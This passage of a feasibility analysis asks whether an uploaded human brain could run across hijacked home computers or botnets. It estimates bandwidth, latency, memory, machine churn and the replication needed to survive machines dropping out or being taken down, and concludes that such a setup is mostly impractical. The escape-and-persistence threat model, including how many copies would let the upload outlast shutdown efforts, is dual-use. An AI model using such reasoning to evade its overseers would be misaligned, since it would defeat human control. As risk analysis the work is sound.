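Four bytes should be enough for each message to identify the neuron that spiked. *BrainScaleS Large Scale Spike Communication using Extoll* (Thommes, Buwen and colleagues, 2019) allows the same amount in its design for linking brain-like chips. Total traffic is then 2 GB a second, or 16 Gbit/s. If 90 percent of connections stay within one machine, traffic between machines falls to 1.6 Gbit/s.

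Home upload speeds range from a few Mbit/s on old copper lines to around 1 Gbit/s on the best consumer fibre, and 50 Mbit/s is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary connection. At that speed, sending the spikes from one simulated second would take 320 seconds. Keeping 90 percent of connections local would cut this to 32 seconds, which is still 32 times slower than real time before counting latency. If each machine then waited 50 ms for the last of its spikes to arrive, every simulated millisecond would take 82 ms, made up of 32 ms of sending and 50 ms of waiting.

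Keeping 90 percent of connections local looks optimistic for the cortex. Pronold and colleagues write that half of a cortical neuron's outgoing connections go to distant targets. A home computer running a piece of cortex would therefore have to send at least about 8 Gbit/s, unless it can combine messages. It would hold only about 50,000 neurons, because cortical neurons have more synapses than average, but each neuron would have correspondingly more messages to send.

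One spike a second may also be too low. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that cortical neurons send up to around ten spikes a second. The traffic grows in proportion to the spike rate.

### What grouping messages would save

Every message on the internet carries an address and other bookkeeping, which take up at least 28 bytes in the most common format. Sending each four-byte spike alone would therefore take 32 bytes and raise the traffic from 16 Gbit/s to 128 Gbit/s. Collecting spikes for the same destination and sending them together would reduce the bookkeeping. Thommes and colleagues' design fits up to 124 spikes into one packet and sends it when it is full or when the most urgent spike can't be delayed any longer. In a full packet, the bookkeeping would add only about 6 percent.

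But there wouldn't be enough spikes to fill the packets. If each machine sends 500 million spikes a second to 340,000 others, each destination gets about 1,500 a second, or one or two per millisecond. The sender can't hold spikes for longer than d without slowing the emulation. Grouping them would reduce the 128 Gbit for each simulated second to about 75 Gbit, and most of that would still be bookkeeping. Running the emulation slowly wouldn't fill the packets either, because the number of spikes in each simulated millisecond stays the same.

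A machine could also send one copy of a spike to each destination, however many synapses the neuron has there. Pronold and colleagues' companion paper has a formula that shows how much this would save. In a randomly wired network of N neurons, a machine with S synapses receives spikes from about

N × (1 − e^(−S/N))

different neurons. With N = 86 billion and S = 500 million, the answer is 498.5 million. About 99.4 percent of the synapses on a home computer would have a source neuron to themselves, so there would be almost no duplicates to remove.

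Real wiring would require less traffic than this, because an axon that reaches a distant region usually branches there and forms many synapses close together. If 90 percent of connections are local and each neuron's other 200 synapses are on just 20 machines, the traffic falls to 160 Mbit/s, plus some bookkeeping data, which a good fibre connection could carry. Nobody knows whether such an arrangement exists for a whole human brain. Still, clever placement of neurons could greatly reduce the bandwidth needed, though it would not change the latency between two houses.

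The emulation might do better to ignore lost messages than to request them again. With random wiring, the machines would send each other about 90 billion packets for every simulated millisecond. If one in a million went missing, 90,000 would be lost in that millisecond, and requesting them again would take at least another round trip. Real synapses also often fail to pass on a spike, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, errors smaller than the brain's own noise are acceptable.

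### Cutting the brain between the hemispheres

The best place to divide a brain in two is probably between the hemispheres. The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins them, contains about 200 million fibres, far fewer than the 170 trillion synapses.

Each spike has to cross only once, because its fibre's branches are all on the far side. At one spike per second per fibre and four bytes per spike, the whole bundle carries 6.4 Gbit/s, or 3.2 Gbit/s in each direction if half the fibres run each way. Grouping spikes into packets works well here because there are only two sites, and each would send the other 100,000 spikes per simulated millisecond, easily enough to fill the packets.

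The delays are longer too. If the fastest nerve fibres take 5 ms to carry a signal, a link with a latency of up to 5 ms would keep up with real time, and in principle it could be 1,000 km long. Over a 50 ms link, the emulation would run at a tenth of the speed of a living brain. A 10 Gbit/s line between two data centres in the same country would therefore be enough, even if the neurons spiked three times a second.

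These figures are somewhat too favourable. The limit depends on the shortest delay, so a few unusually fast fibres could slow the whole emulation. Its makers might give those fibres a slightly longer delay, which would distort the brain far less than delaying everything. The hemispheres have links besides the corpus callosum, and the brainstem and cerebellum lie across the midline. A complete cut would sever more than 200 million fibres, some of them short.

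An emulated mind might still work with a bad link between its parts. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, in some people with severe epilepsy, and the patients could still hold a conversation and look after themselves. But losing the link did affect them. In experiments, one hemisphere often couldn't report what the other had seen.

Splitting the brain between its hemispheres does very little to help a network of home computers run it. Each hemisphere still needs about 1.35 petabytes of memory, or 170,000 machines with 8 GB each. Using those machines would mean cutting each hemisphere into 170,000 pieces, with nearly all the cuts in much worse places than the boundary between the hemispheres.

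### Adding more machines can make a simulation slower

The limits so far come from arithmetic, but researchers have also measured what happens when they spread simulated neurons over many processors.

Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time cortical simulations*, simulated ten seconds of activity in a network of 20,480 neurons on processors connected by InfiniBand. Each of the program's processes ran part of the network, and all of them exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond.

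| Processes | Running time | Share spent on communication |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 seconds | 0.6% |
| 32 | 9.15 seconds | 22.7% |
| 256 | 237 seconds | 91.7% |

With 32 processes, the simulation was slightly faster than real time. With eight times as many, it was 26 times slower than that.

The links had far more capacity than the spikes needed. At the measured rate of 3.2 spikes a second per neuron, the whole network produces about 65 spikes per simulated millisecond. But 256 processes that all write to each other send some 65,000 messages in that time, and each message has a fixed overhead even if it contains almost nothing. Ammendola and colleagues, from the same research team, found the same in related tests, where the average message was about 40 bytes when each processor core simulated around a thousand neurons. They concluded that ordinary networks move large amounts of data well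 but are bad at moving many small messages quickly.

Simula and colleagues also tested small boards with ARM processors, the type found in phones, on ordinary 1 Gbit/s Ethernet, and saw a similar pattern. It's hard to say how much of the slowness came from the Ethernet, because the boards were also five to ten times slower than the Intel processors at the calculations themselves. Processors and networks have improved since 2018, so the exact numbers are out of date. Sending many small messages would be a bigger problem on the internet, where each one takes thousands of times longer to arrive.

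### Small patches are fast, but joined patches are slow

Computers can now simulate a small piece of cortex faster than real time. Senk and colleagues collected results for the square-millimetre model, which researchers use as a standard speed test. In 2018, a cluster of 12 servers took about 2.5 seconds to simulate each second of activity. By 2023, a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers, ran the model almost four times faster than real time, and a set of 35 specially programmed boards ran it 20 times faster than real time.

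The graphics card result may be the most encouraging one for running a brain on home computers, because it suggests that a good gaming computer has enough processing power for its share of a simple model. A human cortex with 16 billion neurons is about 160,000 patches of 100,000 neurons each.

But the speed test is easier than an emulation because it uses simple neurons and doesn't include learning. Senk and colleagues also point out that a program can pass it by using a single strength for all synapses of the same kind, or by generating the connections from a formula as needed. These shortcuts save a great deal of memory, but an upload couldn't use either because its synapses have to match those of a particular person.

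Speed also drops when the patches have to communicate. Golosio and colleagues simulated one square millimetre of each of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. They ran each area on its own GPU in a research cluster, and each simulated second took about 15 seconds. According to Senk and colleagues' figures, the same type of GPU took 1.8 seconds per simulated second to run a single patch in 2018. Joining the patches seems to have slowed the simulation roughly eightfold, although the comparison is loose because the two simulations used different software and different models.

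Researchers disagree about what most slows large neural simulations. Golosio and colleagues say that sending spikes between machines is the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Pronold and colleagues found that the simulator NEST spent most of its time delivering spikes within each machine, because the processor has to fetch synapses from scattered places in memory. But they also found that beyond 512 processes, communication time grew until delivery took less than half of the total, which partly reconciles the two views. A network of 340,000 home computers would run far more than 512 processes.

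Golosio and colleagues also ran a randomly wired network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Based on its memory use, they estimate that JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human cortex. The estimate covers only memory, not how fast the simulation would run.

### Simulations as large as a human brain

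*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more technical account of the same work and compares it with earlier simulations, the largest of which are shown in the table. The K computer was a Japanese supercomputer, and Blue Gene/Q was a series of IBM supercomputers.

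| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,481 |
| Sheet of cortex | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Network modelled on a macaque brain | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Cerebellum of human size | 68 billion | not given | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 416 |
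| Lu and colleagues' whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

Lu and colleagues' simulation took about 120 seconds to simulate one second when the average neuron spiked 30 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes a second, and 65 seconds at 7. Reducing the rate from 15 to 7 saved less than a fifth of the time, so at one spike a second the simulation would probably still be dozens of times slower than real time.

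The simulation falls far short of an emulation. Its large-scale structure comes from brain scans of one of the researchers, but the scans don't show individual synapses, so the program connects individual neurons at random within that structure. It has no learning, and no synaptic delays beyond the 1 ms between exchanges. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, a twelfth of the 2.7 petabytes that the five-compartment model needs for its synapses.

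Even the 47.8 trillion synapses that Lu and colleagues report may be an overcount. They give cortical neurons an average of 1,000 incoming connections and cerebellar neurons 100. With their counts of neurons, this comes to about 24 trillion connections, almost exactly half the reported number. Every connection in the model acts through two types of receptor, so they seem to have counted each one twice. If so, the simulation has about a seventh of the connections in the 170 trillion estimate.

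Lu and colleagues blame the low speed on memory access and communication rather than arithmetic, even though 200 Gbit/s links connected the nodes. The measured sending rates between nodes were only 6 to 11 Gbit/s, but that is still more than a hundred times what a 50 Mbit/s home connection could send.

They also tried an artificial brain in which each small block of tissue connected only to two neighbours. It ran much faster than a model of the same size with realistic wiring. A speed record for a simply wired network is therefore weak evidence of how fast a brain would run.

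Lu and colleagues' method of placing neurons cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half, compared with filling the GPUs one after another. Du, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, tested an earlier version with 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs. They put neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU and sorted the GPUs into groups, with spikes between groups sent through a relay. Each GPU then contacted an average of 88 others directly, down from 1,552.

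Du and colleagues report that this reduced the running time from over four and a half hours to less than half a second, a factor of more than 40,000. Better placement cut the heaviest traffic by roughly a third, and the relays cut it by half, but those reductions can't explain so large a speed-up. More likely, the original version had stalled under too many connections. Du and colleagues don't say how much brain activity each run simulated. If it was a full second, the simulation ran faster than real time, which would be surprising because the whole-brain version took more than a minute.

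Relays would be less useful on the internet than in a supercomputer, where an extra stop adds a few microseconds. Between homes, an extra stop could add another 50 ms, and with d = 1 ms the emulation would then run at least 100 times slower than real time.

The whole-brain simulation exchanged signals every simulated millisecond with a latency of 5 microseconds, so the d/L limit would have allowed it to run 200 times faster than real time. It ran 65 times slower than real time because other factors limited its speed. Each simulated millisecond took 65 ms, which is longer than a message needs to cross the Atlantic. If every exchange had taken another 50 ms, the simulation would have taken less than twice as long. Latency rules out a real-time upload on home computers, but for an upload that already runs slowly, the volume of traffic could easily be the bigger problem.

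## What can networks of volunteered or hijacked computers compute?

The earlier figure of 340,000 home computers assumes that each one has 8 GB of free memory and a 50 Mbit/s upload link, and is never switched off. Real networks of other people's machines fall short of these assumptions. The best records come from volunteer computing. Botnets are harder to count, and most of the largest recent ones consist of devices much weaker than a home computer.

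### Folding@home

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. In early 2020, when it turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the network peaked at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, using about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak speed of the fastest supercomputer at the time.

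They call the estimate conservative because it assumes that every device was slower than hardware from before 2015. They also counted only the devices that took part within a three-day window. Folding@home's own total was higher, at 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s according to AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*. That total includes every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, some of which had presumably left by then. An emulation could use only the machines that were on at the same moment, which would be fewer than either count.

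Even so, Folding@home had enough computing power for an upload. The event-driven version of the five-compartment model needs about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run in real time, a third of the conservative estimate of the network's peak. A million devices could also have held the model's synapses if each had set aside 2.7 GB of memory.

But Folding@home's machines never had to work together. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, its software divides the research into "work units", small simulations that run independently. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers to collect a work unit and again to return the result, which can be tens of minutes to a few days later.

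The COVID-19 project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein motion, an enormous amount for this field, by running many short simulations from different starting points. That suits biologists, who want to know which shapes a protein takes and how often. Some of the work had to happen in order, because the researchers ran the simulations in batches. After each batch, they built a statistical map of the shapes that had appeared and started the next batch from the most promising ones. Within a batch, the machines worked independently.

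Nobody could run a mind this way. What a person thinks on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday, so one computer can't simulate Tuesday while another is still simulating Monday. The regions of a brain aren't independent either. They exchange spikes every millisecond or so, and a half-hour work unit is about 1.8 million times longer than that.

### BOINC

BOINC, software that many volunteer projects share, organizes work in much the same way. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010) describes a project's server as a master and the volunteers' computers as workers. When *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* analysed one project's machines in 2006, direct communication between volunteers' computers was still only planned.

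The machines in that analysis could have stored 7.74 petabytes on disk, nearly three times what the synapses of the five-compartment model need. But together they could read only 5.27 terabytes a second. Reading every synapse once would have taken eight and a half minutes. A program that updated every synapse at every step would have needed about two months for each simulated second.

According to *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018), BOINC had 858,000 active computers with a combined 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 26 billion FLOP/s per computer. *BOINC* (2019) put the total at 9.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, from about 4 million processor cores and 560,000 GPUs. The two figures may come from different ways of counting, since the total probably didn't quadruple in a year.

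BOINC seems to have shrunk since 2018, when it had 175,000 active volunteers. BOINC Synergy's *BOINC Central*, a page on a fan wiki, gives 34,236 for 2021. GPUGRID (2026), a single BOINC project, lists 1,754 active computers.

These numbers aren't an upper limit on how many machines an intruder could gather. In 2018, BOINC's volunteers made up less than 0.005 percent of the world's population, and a botnet doesn't need volunteers.

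### The largest botnets

911 S5 was the closest match to the network of home computers in the upload scenario. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes a network of millions of home Windows computers that its operators allegedly built between 2014 and 2022. The director of the FBI called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever". Customers paid to send their internet traffic through the hijacked computers, so that a fraudster's traffic from abroad would appear to come from an ordinary household. The alleged administrator earned about $99 million from the service.

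The press release also gives the number of internet addresses linked to the computers, which is 19 million. Many home connections get a new address from time to time, so one computer can account for several addresses over eight years. The total number of computers over those eight years may also be much larger than the number in the network at any one time.

More recent botnets consist mostly of cheaper devices. BadBox 2.0 had over 10 million, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), and its operators used them for advertising fraud. The devices included TV streaming boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems, according to TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet which has infected millions*.

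In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four more botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that they included over three million devices in total, mostly devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The operators rented out the botnets for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or server with so much traffic that it stops working.

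Researchers at the security company XLab watched part of KimWolf directly. *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 1.36 million active addresses on 3 December 2025, 1.83 million the next day and 1.5 million the day after, with about 2.7 million different addresses over the three days. The researchers estimate that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices, mainly TV boxes. They explain that the devices are never all online together because they are in different time zones and people switch them off at night.

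Other estimates vary widely. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* gives more than one million devices for KimWolf, while Akamai, an internet company that helped with the March operation, estimates 1 to 4 million for KimWolf and Aisuru together. Adding the totals for separate botnets can also count some devices twice, since XLab found that these two had shared many devices.

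The operators of these botnets made money by selling the use of home internet addresses or the ability to send a lot of traffic at once, not by selling combined computing power. Criminals use some botnets to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but each machine makes its own guesses without needing results from the others. According to O'Reilly's *Silence on the Wire*, an early scheme for getting other people's computers to solve maths problems without the owners' knowledge proved impractical because preparing and sending the pieces took too much computation and bandwidth.

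### Do these networks have enough memory and computing power?

The table assumes that all of each network's devices are on at once, which is generous. The X96Q, one of the TV boxes that XLab found in KimWolf, comes with 1 or 2 GB of memory, so half a gigabyte of free memory per device seems reasonable for both KimWolf and BadBox 2.0. Their speed of 10 billion FLOP/s per device is a rough guess. For 911 S5, the table assumes a million computers online, each with 4 GB free and the average speed of a BOINC computer in 2018. It also assumes 4 GB per device for Folding@home.

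| Network | Devices | Total free memory | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 1 million | 4 PB | 10^18 |
| 911 S5 | 1 million | 4 PB | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| KimWolf | 1.8 million | 0.9 PB | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| BadBox 2.0 | 10 million | 5 PB | 10^17 |
| *Needed for the event-driven five-compartment model in real time* | | *2.7 PB* | *3.2 × 10^17* |

KimWolf has too little memory to hold the emulation. BadBox 2.0 has enough, and its processors could do the arithmetic at about a third of real-time speed. Its total computing power is close to the 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s of Sotala's imagined botnet, because it has nearly 30 times as many devices, each about 30 times less powerful.

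Some real botnets may, in theory, have enough memory and computing power for a slow upload. But spreading a brain over small devices makes the communication problem worse. A device with half a gigabyte of memory could hold about 31 million synapses, as many as in a patch of cortex less than 0.2 mm across, so a larger share of the connections would cross between devices than with larger devices.

### How much traffic can a botnet send?

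DDoS attacks give a rough measure of a botnet's bandwidth. The largest attacks from these botnets reached about 30 Tbit/s (30 million Mbit/s). If between 1.8 and 3 million devices took part, each sent an average of 10 to 17 Mbit/s. If the number was closer to the 450,000 addresses that XLab reports for another attack, each sent an average of about 67 Mbit/s. The earlier assumption of 50 Mbit/s for a home connection therefore looks reasonable, or slightly generous.

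In the favourable case where 90 percent of connections stay within one machine, an emulation has to send 544 Tbit between machines for each simulated second. A botnet of TV boxes with 30 Tbit/s would need about 18 seconds to send that much.

The number of separate messages is a bigger problem. Akamai puts the record for these botnets at 14 billion packets a second. A simulated brain with random wiring, spread across 340,000 machines, would send about 90 billion packets for every simulated millisecond. At the record rate, it would run about 6,400 times slower than real time. Real wiring would need fewer packets, though nobody knows how many fewer.

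An attack is also far easier to run than an emulation, because the devices send traffic to a target and don't need to wait for an answer. If a thousand of them drop out, the traffic falls slightly. Attacks reach their peak rates only in short bursts, whereas an emulation would need the bandwidth for as long as it ran.

### Language models over the internet

Some artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to each other, run across the internet. They tolerate delay much better than a simulated brain would.

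Petals, a system that Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2022, lets volunteers run a large language model together. Each volunteer's machine holds a few of the model's layers. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the machines run their layers in turn, each sending its result to the next. Fourteen servers in Europe and North America ran a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) at a little less than one token a second.

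That speed, about one word a second, is tolerable for a chatbot and is about what we would expect from the network delay. Each step sends a list of 14,336 numbers from one machine to the next. At two bytes per number, the list is about 29 KB and takes 5 ms to send at 50 Mbit/s. With another 50 ms of latency per step, 14 steps take roughly 0.8 seconds, before counting any computation.

An emulation with 1 ms between exchanges needs 1,000 rounds of messages for each simulated second, compared with 14 for each token in Petals. Each round also involves every machine at once, because spikes travel in all directions. In Petals, only one machine at a time has to send data for a given conversation, and the obvious place to divide the model is between its layers. The brain has no similarly clean boundaries that would divide it into pieces small enough for a home computer.

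Petals can also replace a lost machine fairly easily. The parameters don't change while the model runs, so a new machine can download them. The user's computer keeps a record of what it sent to the lost machine and sends it to the new one. An emulation's synapses change all the time, so a new machine would have no up-to-date copy to download.

Training a language model takes more communication than running one, because the machines normally share their corrections to the parameters after every step. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own complete copy of the model on different text for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes, update every copy to match, and repeat. In a test with eight sites, this worked as well as sharing after every step, with 500 times less communication.

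In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The servers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time. When they were spread around the world, sharing results took about 8 minutes, so the processors were busy 83 percent of the time. In 2025, the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by having scattered machines generate answers to problems and send them back. Answers from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model were still useful.

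These methods work because training can settle on any set of parameters that performs well, so copies of a model can train separately for half an hour and still be averaged into a good one. An emulation, however, has to follow one particular sequence of brain states. If two halves of an emulated brain ran for 38 minutes without exchanging spikes, averaging the results would not reproduce what the whole brain would have done.

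The training runs also used powerful hardware. Each INTELLECT-1 server had eight H100s and could hold the whole model, but no hijacked home computer could hold a whole emulated human brain. The runs are therefore much stronger evidence that a few data centres could share work than that 340,000 households could.

### What happens when machines leave?

*BOINC* lists churn, the turnover of participating computers, among the main difficulties of volunteer computing, although a project loses at most a few days of one computer's work when a machine leaves.

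Suppose that the average hijacked computer stays online for ten hours at a time. A network of 340,000 machines then loses

340,000 / 36,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 machines a second,

or one every 0.11 seconds. Ten hours is a guess. XLab's counts show only that the average KimWolf address appeared on 1.7 of the three days, and some of the missing ones were probably devices that had changed address. If computers stayed on for a week instead, the network would still lose one every 1.8 seconds.

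In one earlier example, an emulation took 82 ms to simulate each millisecond. It would lose a machine about every 1.3 ms of simulated time. If it kept running without the parts of the brain on those machines, a tenth of the brain would be gone after 63 minutes, which the upload would experience as about 46 seconds.

The usual protection for long computations is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state from which it can restart. The copy has to be on a different machine, because a computer's disk can't be reached after it leaves the network. Uploading 8 GB at 50 Mbit/s takes 21 minutes, and about 12,000 machines would leave in that time. If the whole emulation went back to its last checkpoint whenever a machine left, it would restart nine times a second and make no progress.

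Restoring only the missing piece would be better. A new machine could download the saved copy and then replay the spikes that had arrived since. But the download alone would take minutes, and the rest of the brain would have to wait.

The alternative is to run each piece on several machines at once. When one of them leaves, the others continue, and one sends its current state to a replacement. The emulation loses a piece only if every machine with a copy leaves before a replacement is ready. With N pieces, r copies of each, an average session of S seconds and R seconds to prepare a replacement, the number of pieces lost per second is roughly

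(N × r / S) × (R / S)^(r−1)

The first part is the rate at which machines leave, and the second is the chance that the other copies are all missing when that happens. With N = 340,000, S = 36,000 and R = 1,280 (the 21 minutes it takes to send 8 GB), this gives:

| Copies of each piece | Machines | Memory | Average time until a piece is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340,000 | 2.7 PB | 0.1 seconds |
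| 2 | 680,000 | 5.4 PB | 1.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 8.2 PB | 28 seconds |
| 4 | 1.4 million | 10.9 PB | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 1.7 million | 13.6 PB | 3.7 hours |
| 6 | 2 million | 16.3 PB | 3.6 days |

An emulation might therefore survive churn with five or six copies and an occasional checkpoint in case all of them disappear. But running one slow upload this way would take around two million home computers, each with 8 GB free and all online at once. 911 S5 is the only botnet described here that might have had that many home computers, and they were probably never all online together.

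Running six copies of each piece also multiplies total traffic by six, because every spike has to reach all the copies of the piece it is going to. The copies of the sending piece can share this work so that no machine sends more than before. Preparing replacements adds less traffic. Each machine has to send its 8 GB only about once every ten hours, which takes 21 minutes and uses an average of 3.6 percent of its upload capacity. During the transfer it has little capacity left for spikes, so another copy has to send them.

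The copies also have to stay identical. Different processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, and in a chaotic system like the brain those differences grow. The program would need to make every type of processor round the same way, or keep correcting the copies to match one of them, which would take more bandwidth.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that machines leave the network independently. People in the same country tend to switch off their computers at about the same time, and a power cut or police operation can remove many machines at once. Spreading the copies over several time zones would reduce the risk from nightly shutdowns and power cuts, but the spikes would then have further to travel.

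## Could a slower or simplified emulation fit on such a network?

The estimate of two million home computers is for one upload that keeps all its biological detail. Someone who still thinks the scenario is possible could propose running the upload more slowly, making the model smaller, or waiting until home computers have far more memory.

### What slowing down makes easier

An upload running at a hundredth of real-time speed would take 100 days to live through one day, but it would need a hundredth of the computing power and bandwidth. The table shows the effect for the event-driven five-compartment model on 340,000 home computers, assuming that 90 percent of connections stay within one computer and that signals between computers have a biological delay of at least 1 ms.

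| | Real time | 1/100 of real time | 1/1,000 of real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (FLOP/s) | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Longest tolerable latency | 1 ms | 100 ms | 1 second |
| Upload speed per computer | 1.6 Gbit/s | 16 Mbit/s | 1.6 Mbit/s |
| Memory for the synapses | 2.7 PB | 2.7 PB | 2.7 PB |
| Computers lost per subjective second | 9 | 940 | 9,400 |

An upload running at a hundredth of real time could send its spikes over ordinary home internet connections and tolerate a latency of 50 ms. Each computer would need about 9 billion FLOP/s, a third of what the average BOINC computer had in 2018. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a slow upload on home computers, provided that few enough of its neural connections run between computers. If half of them did, sending the spikes and waiting for them would make the upload more than 200 times slower than real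 time.

Slowing down doesn't help with memory, and it makes churn worse from the upload's point of view.

### Why a slow upload needs as much memory as a fast one

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, uses two emulations, Anna and Ben, to explain the memory problem. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power, but both need about the same amount of memory to store the contents of their brains.

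Grace was collecting figures for Robin Hanson, who wanted to know how slow the slowest emulations would be in an economy where running them costs money. The cost of the hardware for an emulation at speed s is roughly

cost = C × s + M

where C is the cost of enough computing power for real time and M is the cost of the memory. While C × s is much larger than M, halving the speed almost halves the cost. Once M is the larger part, slowing down further saves very little. Hanson therefore expected the slowest emulations to run at about s = M/C, where the two costs are equal.

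Hanson put this speed at between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. An emulation running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. In the blog post *The Ghosts Of Em*, he writes that the ratio he used to estimate this speed seems to have changed little over four decades, which gives him some hope that it will hold in future.

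On those numbers, slowing an upload down could cut the hardware it needs by a factor of billions, but with the five-compartment model it would free hardly any H100s. In real time, the event-driven version of that model needs 34,000 H100s to hold the synapses and only about 5,000 to do the arithmetic. Running it more slowly would reduce the H100s needed for arithmetic, but it would still have to hold the same synapses in memory.

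Hard disks are much cheaper than an H100's memory, so with disks, slowing the emulation further would still save money. At roughly $15 a terabyte, enough disks for the synapses would cost about $40,000, while 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $150 million. The two costs would be equal at a speed a few thousand times slower than real time, which is still far faster than Hanson's range. Part of the gap probably comes from using different brain models. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 figures involve about 8,000 times as much arithmetic per byte of memory as the event-driven model, and slowing down saves more when a model does more arithmetic.

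For someone using hijacked computers, the number of machines matters more than their price. KimWolf, the botnet of TV boxes, would have over five times the computing power needed to run the upload at a hundredth of real time. But it would have only a third of the memory needed, and running the upload more slowly wouldn't reduce that requirement.

### Could the synapses stay on disk?

A slow upload could store its synapse data on the computers' solid-state drives instead of in memory. If each home computer had 200 GB of free disk space, 13,500 of them could hold all 2.7 petabytes. This is the best argument for running slowly, because it reduces the number of machines by a factor of 25.

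Reading the data might be manageable if the program stored each neuron's synapses side by side, so that it could fetch them together whenever that neuron spiked. At one spike per neuron per simulated second, the program would have to read the drive's 200 GB roughly once for each simulated second. A drive that reads 2 GB a second would take about 100 seconds to do that.

Writing the changes back is harder, because solid-state drives wear out. Manufacturers typically rate a 1 TB consumer drive for about 600 TB of writing. Rewriting 200 GB for each simulated second would reach that total in 50 minutes of the upload's life. Better software might keep some of the changes in memory and write to the drive less often, but it would have to reduce the writing enormously for the drives to last months of the upload's life.

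Using fewer machines also means sharing the traffic among fewer internet connections. If 90 percent of the connections between neurons still stayed within one machine, sending the spikes for one simulated second would take about 800 seconds at 50 Mbit/s. Larger pieces of brain should keep more of these connections inside them, so the real time might be shorter. But replacing a lost piece would take almost nine hours, because it means copying 200 GB at the same speed. We guessed earlier that an average computer stays online for ten hours, so many would leave before they had finished copying their data to a replacement.

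### What could such a slow mind do?

At a hundredth of real time, an upload would need more than eight hours for five minutes of thought. Saying a five-second sentence would take over eight minutes, and reading a book that takes a person eight hours would take about a month. The upload could write letters, but it couldn't hold a conversation at normal speed or react quickly to events.

A slowed upload could still write ordinary programs that ran at full speed, and check on them occasionally. Those programs would have to handle anything urgent themselves, so much of what the upload achieved would depend on how good they were.

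The upload would experience one day for every 100 days that passed for the people trying to stop it. If they needed six months to shut down the botnet, the upload would have less than two days to respond. The operators of 911 S5 allegedly ran their network for eight years, in which time the upload would have experienced 29 days.

Churn makes this worse. The network of 340,000 computers would lose about 940 of them per subjective second, and the average computer would stay for six subjective minutes. With six copies of each piece, the earlier formula gives 3.6 days until a piece disappears completely, which the upload would experience as 52 minutes. A seventh copy would extend this to about 21 subjective hours but require 2.4 million computers in total. Each time a piece disappeared completely, the upload would have to return to a saved state and would forget everything since.

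### Fifteen H100s to match a human brain?

Making the model smaller could help much more than slowing it down, and one well-known estimate suggests that it could be made much smaller. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Fifteen H100s, at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, would provide 10^15 FLOP/s.

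Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the signals in the brain. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike per synapse, that takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows each of the brain's 10^11 neurons between 100 and a million FLOP/s for computing when it spikes, which gives the same range.

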